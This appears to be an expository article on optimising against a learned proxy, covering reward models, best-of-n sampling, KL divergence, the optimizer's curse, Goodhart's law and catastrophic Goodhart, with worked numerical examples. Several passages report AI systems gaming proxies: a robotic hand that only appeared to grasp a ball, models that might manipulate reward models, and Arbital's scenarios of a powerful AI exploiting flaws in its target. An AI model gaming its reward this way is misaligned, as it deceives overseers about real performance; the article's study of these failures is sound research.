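# Optimising against a learned proxy for a hidden objective

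## The hidden objective, its learned estimate and the ways of choosing

Optimising against a learned proxy means choosing among options by their estimated value, because nobody can observe their true value at the moment of choice. The estimate is learned from limited data, and the chooser takes the option that scores highest. The problem arises in machine learning, engineering design and ordinary administration. A company wants its language model to give helpful answers but cannot measure helpfulness directly, so its engineers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then pick answers by its scores. A laboratory uses predictions of how tightly each design will bind its target to decide which protein to synthesise. A foundation funds the project with the best forecast. The language model is the main example below, and the protein and the project are discussed where they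 differ from it.

A candidate is anything the agent may choose: a text, a design, an action. The true objective is the function that measures how good a candidate really is, and the agent cannot observe it when choosing. The proxy is the estimate the agent uses to rank candidates. A reward model is a proxy trained on human or synthetic judgements of a language model's outputs. The base distribution is the distribution candidates come from before the proxy has any influence. Examples are the language model's ordinary answers to a prompt, the sequences a protein generator produces, and the applications the foundation receives in a normal year.

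Even the true objective may not capture what people want. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of the problem, explicitly sets aside cases where human preference fails to track what people care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention one such case, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Their experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the human judgements behind it, not the gap between those judgements and what people want.

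### Fitting a proxy to comparisons

The rules of Go define the objective. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no such rules, so the score has to come from data. They add that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one, which makes comparisons the more practical data to collect.

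*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical item from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The label marks the second answer as better. That answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a single label doesn't show which of these properties led to the preference. A reward model fitted to many such labels may learn to reward any of these properties.

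The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

An output has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, about 73% when it leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Engineers fit the model by looking for the scoring function that makes people's actual choices most probable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. They took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The labels were noisy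 even after careful instruction. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Every answer has one fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. The paper also contrasts a public ranking of chatbots, which could draw on 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with a reward model's training set, which typically compares each answer once, so that N answers yield only N/2 comparisons. This is too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, so the reward model computes the score from features of the text. It can therefore score answers that no person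 has compared, which make up nearly all the answers an optimiser considers, but those scores are predictions.

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a reward model has no natural zero. Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that a correct ranking is enough for choosing outputs. This is right for any method that picks the output with the top score, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the size of the differences.

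### Four ways of choosing

The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n candidates independently from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one that scores highest. It requires no further training of the language model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) emphasises that only the reward model needs an update when preferences change. Small values of n already help. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, OpenAI found that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the answers, and that best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. The drawback is that every answer delivered requires n generations.

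Reinforcement learning moves most of that cost into training. The language model generates answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the base distribution. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

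where $\pi_0$ is the base distribution, $\pi$ the model in training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write both penalised reinforcement learning and best-of-n as reweightings of the base distribution that give more weight to higher-scoring answers. The ideal solution of penalised reinforcement learning multiplies an answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, whereas best-of-n uses only the answer's rank. Doubling all scores therefore changes the result of penalised reinforcement learning but not that of best-of-n.

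Gradient ascent on an input needs no generator. Suppose the proxy is a neural network that predicts binding strength, and the designer encodes a protein as a list of numbers. A program computes which small change to those numbers would raise the prediction fastest, makes the change, and repeats, without altering the proxy. Unless the designer adds a constraint, the design can move far from any protein that anyone has measured.

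Exhaustive search scores every possible candidate and returns the one with the highest score. A foundation with forty applications does this routinely, but it is much harder to compute for free text because there are so many possible answers. Best-of-n approaches the same result because, as *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) observes, it draws from the maximum-reward outputs in the limit of large n.

### Measuring how hard the proxy presses

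For best-of-n, the number n is itself a measure of selection pressure. A measure that also covers reinforcement learning is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distribution of chosen candidates and the base distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. OpenAI describes the special case of an agent that draws candidates until one falls in an acceptable set. The divergence then equals minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the base distribution, so accepting only the top 1% of outputs gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

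For best-of-n the standard value takes a few lines. Replace each candidate's proxy score with its quantile $u$, the share of base outputs that score no higher. If ties never occur and no single output has appreciable probability, the quantile of an ordinary output is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent quantiles lies below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The uniform density is 1, and the ratio inside the logarithm is therefore $nu^{n-1}$ as well:

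$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. This comes to about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Going from a thousand draws to sixty thousand adds only about four nats. By OpenAI's special case, the best of 60,000 has moved as far from the base distribution as a rule that accepts one output in 22,000.

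Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when every output is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever repeat one. Long answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound differently and gives corresponding bounds for other divergences.

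Best-of-n achieves a high win rate for a small KL divergence. Gui and colleagues show that its output beats an ordinary one with probability n/(n+1), and that no other reweighting with the same KL divergence raises this probability by as much as one percentage point. But an output wins here if it scores higher on the same function used to rank the samples. If that function is a proxy, the result applies only to the proxy and not to the true objective.

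KL divergence is useful for tracking one method as it optimises harder, but it is a poor basis for ranking two methods because a nat does not mean the same thing in each. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect on the scores. They note that some changes to a model's output raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true score, and that a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect while adding little divergence.

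### Shortfall, regret and overoptimisation

Three terms describe different ways that choosing by a proxy can go wrong. The shortfall is the chosen candidate's proxy score minus its true value. Calculating it requires both to be on the same scale. Raw reward-model scores don't share a scale, so Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to zero, fixed the spread of the true scores and rescaled the proxy to match. Regret is the true value of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one. Overoptimisation is the range in which more selection pressure raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

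In an invented example, the agent draws five candidates in the order A to E. With n = 1 it sees only A, with n = 2 it sees A and B, and so on. Each new candidate happens to have the highest proxy score so far, so the agent always picks the newest one. Regret is relative to the best of all five.

| n | Chosen | Proxy score | True value | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
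| 2 | B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | E | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The proxy is exactly right about A, so the shortfall is zero, yet A is the worst choice in the table. C is the best choice, although the agent overestimates it by a point. B and E have the same regret but very different shortfalls. Overoptimisation can only be seen by comparing rows. It begins after n = 3, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true value drops. The shortfall also grows between n = 1 and n = 2, but the extra draw increases the true value, so a growing shortfall doesn't prove that the agent should have stopped earlier. In real experiments, researchers average the curves over many prompts and draws, because one unlucky candidate would prove little.

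### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart made the narrower claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Neither version gives a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

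In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both a high true value and favourable noise. The project with the best forecast probably owes part of its lead to reviewers' errors in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic variant, and unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The extremal variant arises when selection reaches a region where the relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed to measure, so the usual link between reading and damage fails in the worst storms. Gao and colleagues describe a counterpart in reward models, where longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths found there.

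Causal failures require intervention as well as selection. The agent acts on something that correlates with the objective but does not produce it. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks raises the measure without improving their learning. Answer length can fail in the same way if informative answers tend to be long, because padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

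The adversarial variant involves a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought the language models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the patterns they measured might no longer hold once models could.

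## Why the chosen candidate scores higher than it is worth

Suppose a foundation's reviewers make mistakes but have no bias, so each project's forecasts would average out to its true value if they repeated the review many times. If the foundation funds the project with the highest forecast, that forecast will still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises whenever someone takes imperfect estimates at face value and picks the highest. It happens because picking the highest estimate favours projects whose errors pushed their forecasts up, which is the selection effect that defines the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

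In the simplest example, an analyst compares three alternatives, each worth exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, rising to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. Any choice is equally good, but anyone who budgets on the highest estimate will, on average, get less than they expected.

Smith and Winkler call the shortfall disappointment, while Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, calls it regret.

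### The proof

Write $X_i$ for the true value of candidate $i$ and $S_i$ for its score. Let $k$ be the candidate with the highest score and $m$ the candidate with the highest true value. Then $S_k \ge S_m$, because $k$ won, and $X_m \ge X_k$, because $m$ is the best. It follows that

$$S_k - X_k \;\ge\; S_m - X_k \;\ge\; S_m - X_m$$

We now hold the true values fixed and average over the errors. The errors don't affect which candidate is $m$, so $S_m$ is an unbiased estimate and the right-hand side averages zero. The shortfall on the left therefore averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the argument, adds that the average shortfall is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best candidate.

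This proof doesn't assume normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors. It also shows that the winning score is on average at least as high as the true value of the best candidate, which is slightly stronger than showing this for the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, proves the same result using Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the averages.

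Smith and Winkler also tried three alternatives worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and found that the shortfall was smaller when $\Delta$ was larger. At $\Delta = 1$, the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time and the shortfall averages 0.54. At $\Delta = 3$, the analyst picks it 98% of the time and the shortfall averages only 0.07. These values come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007); the original paper gave 0.22 for $\Delta = 1$ because of a simulation error.

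Shared errors reduce the effect. Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will then pick an overestimate. If both estimates have the same error, the chance is 50%, and the chosen alternative is on average worth what was estimated. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Similarly, an error that raises a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt by the same amount can't change which answer wins.

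### The winner's curse in auctions

The winner's curse is an older idea about bidding. Thaler (1988) traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. When several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, the company with the highest estimate is likely to bid the most and so to overpay, even if each company's estimate is unbiased.

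In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision maker has estimates for many objects. The highest estimate tends to be too high in both cases, for the same statistical reason, but the harm is different. The drilling rights are worth the same to every bidder, so the winner loses money by paying too much. Someone choosing among a language model's answers pays nothing that depends on the score, so an inflated score does harm only if it leads them to pass over a better answer. Writers on online experiments often call the single chooser's problem the "winner's curse" too, as *Valuing Winners* does.

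### One hundred candidates

A language model produces 100 answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. Best-of-100 keeps the answer with the highest score.

Let $F$ and $f$ be the distribution function and density of one true value. The highest of the 100 true values has density $100F(v)^{99}f(v)$, by the same argument as for the quantiles in the KL formula, and its mean, by numerical integration, is 2.51. Each score is the sum of two independent standard normals and has standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the top score averages $\sqrt2$ times as much, or 3.55. True value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score, and the chosen answer is worth 1.77 on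 average. The shortfall is about 1.77 and the regret about 0.73. The proxy overestimates the winner in roughly 99 runs out of 100.

The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates. Regret in this table is relative to the best of the n candidates in that row.

| n | Top score | True value of the chosen candidate | Best true value | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
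| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

The chosen answer keeps improving as n grows, even though shortfall and regret also grow. Regret grows only because the best of 10,000 answers is much better than the best of 100. An agent that stopped at 100 to limit its regret would get a worse answer.

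### The regression formula

The halving in this example is a special case. Let $X$ be the true value, $Z$ an independent error and $S = X + Z$ the score, with $X$ and $Z$ both normal. Take both means to be zero for the moment and define

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The covariance of $X - bS$ with $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X) - b\,(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, which is zero. For jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence, so learning the score doesn't alter the average of $X - bS$, which stays at zero. The expected true value at a score of $c$ is then $bc$. Putting the means back gives

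$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)$$

If the errors and the true values have equal variance, the slope is one half. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, the slope is a quarter, so a candidate that scores four points higher is worth one point more on average.

As long as the candidates differ in true value, the slope is positive. The candidate with the highest score therefore has the highest expected true value, and drawing more candidates raises the expected true value of the winner. A noisier proxy reduces the gain from selection but never makes selection harmful. Overoptimisation therefore can't come from independent normal error with the same variance for every candidate.

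This conclusion depends on normality. With other distributions of finite variance, $b$ still gives the best straight-line prediction, but the true average may curve away from the line, and with heavy-tailed errors that average can fall as the score rises. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a model of skill plus noise in which the average skill of the survivors rises and then falls as selection increases.

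### When some candidates have noisier scores

The formula also assumes that every candidate's error has the same variance. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example in which the variances differ greatly. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate among the good actions will be around $12, and each bad action has about a 37% chance of exceeding that. The agent therefore picks a bad action about 90% of the time and gets about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 if it picked at random.

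*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for boxes with hidden rewards. The chooser sees one unbiased estimate $y_i$ of each box's reward and knows the estimate's standard deviation $\sigma_i$. In an advertising auction, for example, the hidden reward is the rate at which people click on an ad. The paper cites earlier work proving that the largest estimate is not the best choice and suggesting the largest value of $y_i - c\,\sigma_i$ instead, where $c$ is a positive constant. This rule is a simple form of pessimism because it marks down the noisier estimates.

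*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) assumes no prior distribution for the true values. It scores a selection rule by its average regret over the noise, taking the true values that make this average largest. Picking the highest observation can have arbitrarily many times the regret of the best possible rule, even when all the noise is unbiased. The paper's remedy is to adjust each observation by an offset that depends only on that item's noise distribution.

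Both remedies require the chooser to know how noisy each estimate is. When the chooser doesn't know, a very high score is evidence of noise. Suppose true values are standard normal, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the candidates and 3 for the other half. A candidate that scores 2 could easily come from either group and has an expected true value of about 0.78, whereas one that scores 4 almost certainly comes from the noisy group and has an expected true value of only 0.43. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, make the corresponding point about people, that the highest performers need not have the highest expected ability.

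### Ranking by the posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the distribution of true values expected before anyone saw the scores. The result is a posterior mean, the expected true value given the evidence. When the prior and the errors are normal, the regression formula gives this mean, using each candidate's own error variance.

Suppose the true binding strengths of a laboratory's protein designs follow a standard normal distribution. A quick assay whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 gives design A a reading of 4. A careful assay whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 gives design B a reading of 2. The posterior mean of each design's strength is its reading divided by 1 plus the error variance, which is 4/(1+4) = 0.8 for A and 2/(1+0.25) = 1.6 for B. The laboratory should choose B, even though A's reading is twice as high.

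If the prior is right, the expected shortfall disappears. Let $\hat X_i$ be the posterior mean of candidate $i$'s true value $X_i$, and choose the candidate $k$ with the highest posterior mean. The scores alone determine $k$, so the expected value of $X_k$ given the scores is $\hat X_k$. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows, as Smith and Winkler do not, that any other rule using the same scores picks some candidate $j$ with $\hat X_j \le \hat X_k$, so no such rule gets a higher true value on average.

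This is consistent with the proof that unbiased estimates lead to a shortfall, because that proof needs estimates that are right on average for fixed true values. Posterior means don't meet that condition, since they are too low on average for an exceptionally good candidate and too high for an exceptionally bad one. They are right on average for fixed scores, which are what the chooser has.

Shrinking equally noisy scores does not reduce the regret. In the example of 100 answers, taking the posterior mean halves every score and leaves their order unchanged. The agent picks the same answer, now correctly expects 1.77 from it, and still falls 0.73 short of the best one. *Valuing Winners* points out that, in general, regret depends on which option the chooser picks and not on the estimate attached to it. Shrinking these scores therefore doesn't help a company that only needs to choose which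 answer to deliver. It helps when the noise differs between candidates, or when somebody has to decide whether the winner justifies its cost.

A prior that is too wide brings the shortfall back. Suppose the agent with 100 answers believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is really 1. It uses a slope of 0.8, expects 2.84 and receives 1.77. If it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, it expects only 0.71 and receives more than it expected. It picks the same answer in both cases. In the laboratory example, the error can change the decision. With a believed standard deviation of 10, the posterior means become 3.85 for A and 2.00 for B, and A wins again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people's priors are usually too wide, because a wide prior expresses ignorance, and so Bayesian choosers should still expect some disappointment.

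A hierarchical model reduces this dependence by estimating the prior partly from the scores. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a similar hierarchical analysis published a year after Smith and Winkler's. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies hierarchical shrinkage to online experiments. But the scores alone don't show how much of their variance is error. In the example of 100 answers, the variance of the scores would be near 2, whether it came equally from error and differences in true value or almost entirely from differences in true value. The agent also needs to know the error variance, from repeated measurements or from a sample of candidates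 whose true values it has checked.

Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to obtain two independent estimates of each candidate, pick the winner with one and forecast its value with the other. Errors in the second estimate had no influence on the choice, so the forecast is unbiased. This is why machine learning engineers judge a model on test data that they didn't use to select it. However, holding back an estimate makes the choice worse. Suppose each of the 100 scores is the average of two independent readings, each with an error variance of 2. An agent that selects on both readings gets 1.77, while one that keeps a reading back for the forecast gets 1.45. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably not provide independent estimates, because they are likely to share mistakes.

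Even then, the forecast covers only the chosen candidate. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, points out that no unbiased estimator exists for the value of the best candidate. The agent can therefore learn what its chosen candidate is worth and still not know how much better the best one is.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. In Arbital's notation, V is what people truly value and U is the proxy that a powerful AI optimises instead. An AI that looks for high values of U will tend to find places where U exceeds V. Such places are over-represented among the highest values of U, so this happens even if the AI has no intention to cheat. According to Arbital, the problem should grow as AI becomes more powerful, because the AI will search more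 options and can find smaller flaws in U.

If "the problem" means the shortfall, this is true for independent errors of equal size. In the table above, the shortfall rises from 1.09 at ten candidates to 2.72 at ten thousand. But the claim that matters for safety is that V itself ends up low, and in the same table V rises throughout. Arbital accepts the objection, which it credits to Scott Garrabrant, that when U and V are positively correlated normal variables, picking the highest U is the best way to get a high V. The entry also says that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

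A low V can result from unequal noise and an agent that ignores it, as in the example of the ten actions. Arbital also describes an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. The highest possible count might come from covering everything in microscopic smiling faces, which would contain no happiness. Yet a world that maximised human happiness would also have more smiles than usual. Here U has many peaks, and one is close to the peak of V, but the highest is elsewhere. This is an assumption about the shapes of the two functions that Smith and Winkler's theorem does not imply, so it has to be supported by evidence about how learned proxies behave far from their training data.

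Arbital's argument against the Bayesian remedy is partly statistical. A posterior mean computed from a flawed prior is a proxy with errors, and picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean tends to select one whose value is overestimated. The flaw causes a bad choice only if it favours some candidates over others. If an agent misjudges the spread of true values by the same amount for every candidate, and the scores are equally noisy, its forecast is bad but it makes the same choice as it would with the correct spread. Arbital expects a wide search to find and exploit flaws that favour some candidates. That is plausible, but it depends on how many such flaws there are and how bad the affected options would be.

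The remaining argument concerns the definition of the target. An AI could treat U as an uncertain estimate and keep improving it with evidence. Arbital replies by introducing T, the formal target that the designers gave the AI in the hope that it would equal V. Evidence brings U closer to T but does not reduce any difference between T and V. In Arbital's example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains, and the definition turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain about T and treats people's objections as evidence. Once it has scanned a brain in full detail, it is no longer uncertain and stops doing so. An AI that avoids options it is unsure about would lose this protection at the same moment. The argument needs no theorem about noisy estimates, because it follows from the premise that the designers defined T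 wrongly and left the AI no way to treat later objections as evidence of the mistake.

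## When harder selection lowers the true value

Harder selection can raise the true value of the chosen answer even when the proxy score overstates that value. In the example of 100 answers, the shortfall and the true value both kept growing as the agent drew more candidates. Whether harder selection lowers the true value depends on the candidates' average true value at each proxy score.

Rank the outputs of the base distribution by proxy score, and let $m(u)$ be the average true value of the outputs at quantile $u$, where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 the top. The winner of best-of-n has a quantile with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected true value is

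$$v_n = \int_0^1 m(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

As n grows, the weight in this integral moves towards the top of the ranking. If $m$ never falls, neither does $v_n$. Overoptimisation under best-of-n therefore requires a stretch of the ranking where higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. A small dip in $m$ may not be enough to lower $v_n$, because the integral averages over it. For very large n, $v_n$ approaches the average true value at the top of the ranking.

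### Proxies that never cause a decline

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong without changing the order, so best-of-n picks the same candidate as it would using the true values. The same holds for any increasing transformation, such as squaring positive values.

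Penalised reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. The derivative of the expected true value with respect to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty, equals the covariance of proxy score and true value among the model's current outputs. If the proxy is an increasing function of the true value, this covariance is never negative, so reducing $\beta$ can't lower the expected true value. With an imperfect proxy, the covariance can start positive and turn negative as $\beta$ shrinks and the outputs change. Overoptimisation begins when it turns negative.

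Independent normal error of equal variance is harmless too, because by the regression formula the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. Any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, such as uniform, logistic or exponential error, is also harmless, because a higher score always shifts the odds towards the better of two possible true values, whatever the distribution of true values.

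In the blog post *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth sets out to build a model in which optimising something close to the real goal gives worse results than not optimising at all. Wentworth calls this "surprisingly non-trivial", because a proxy made of the objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size doesn't produce that result.

Wentworth uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. The economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Changing the mould affects both number and size, and a smaller mould can raise the count by making worse nails. But a mould picked at random is as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking an absurdly large one improves both number and size. Harm becomes likely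 once the factory has made every change that improves one quality without worsening another. At that point, called a Pareto optimum, any further gain in number must come with worse size or strength. The total value can still rise for a while if the factory was making too few nails, but continued pressure to raise the count eventually lowers it.

A reader's comment under the post reduces this to two variables. The true objective is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$, and the agent can choose any point with $x^2+y^2\le 2$. The best point is (1, 1), with a true value of 2, while the proxy is highest at $(\sqrt2, 0)$, where the true value is 1.41. Selecting by $x$ can raise the true value when the candidates are poor and lower it when they are already good. If the candidates are spread evenly over the whole disc, the average of $y$ is zero at every $x$, so the average true value at each $x$ is $x$. The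 average true value under best-of-n therefore rises steadily from 0 towards 1.41 as n grows. If the candidates are instead spread evenly along the boundary between (0, √2) and (√2, 0), where every gain in $x$ lowers $y$, the average starts at 1.80 and falls towards the same 1.41.

### Three outputs

Three possible outputs are enough to show overoptimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a language model that gives a good answer (true value 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy score is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. The bad answer has so much of the irrelevant feature that it scores 0.64, just ahead of the good answer at 0.62. The mediocre answer scores 0.48.

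Gans used the example for reinforcement learning, but best-of-n is easy to calculate. The bad answer wins whenever it appears among the n draws, and the mediocre answer wins only if all n draws are mediocre. This gives

$$v_n = 0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^n - 0.3\times 0.49^n$$

| n | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
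| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| limit | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The last term of the formula shrinks quickly, because a few draws are enough to find a good answer and discard the mediocre ones, while the middle term shrinks slowly as the rare bad answer becomes more likely to turn up. The true value therefore rises up to n = 4 and falls afterwards. From n = 19 on, the agent would do better to deliver the first answer it draws.

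Over the model's ordinary outputs, the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.88. An engineer who tested the proxy on a hundred of these outputs would find about two bad ones and would probably judge the proxy to be good. The proxy orders the common answers correctly, but it overrates one rare answer, which is almost certain to appear and have the highest score in a few hundred draws.

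In penalised reinforcement learning, the expected true value also rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. It peaks at about 0.86 when $\beta$ is near 0.035 and falls to 0.4 in the limit that Gans describes. The bad answer scores only 0.02 higher than the good one on the proxy, so the penalty must be very weak before training makes the bad answer much more likely than the good one.

The true value rises at first because the outputs that the proxy overrates are rare. Wahi compares two proxies on the same five outputs. One overrates two rare outputs, and best-of-n raises the expected true value from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8 before it falls towards 0.10. The other overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the base distribution. With that proxy, the expected true value drops from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and keeps falling.

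These examples depend on a link between error and true value, since the proxy overrates bad outputs in particular. The error need not be enormous, as all scores lie between 0 and 1.

### Errors with heavy tails

A decline is also possible when error and true value are unrelated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the central result. Let $X$ be the true value, $Z$ an independent error and $S = X+Z$ the score, and let the agent accept a random candidate among those with a score of at least $t$. The theorem has three conditions:

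- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of the two is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- The error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. For some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\,P(X>t)/P(Z>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[X \mid S\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

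In the limit, an agent that accepts only extreme proxy scores achieves no more true value than one that picks at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

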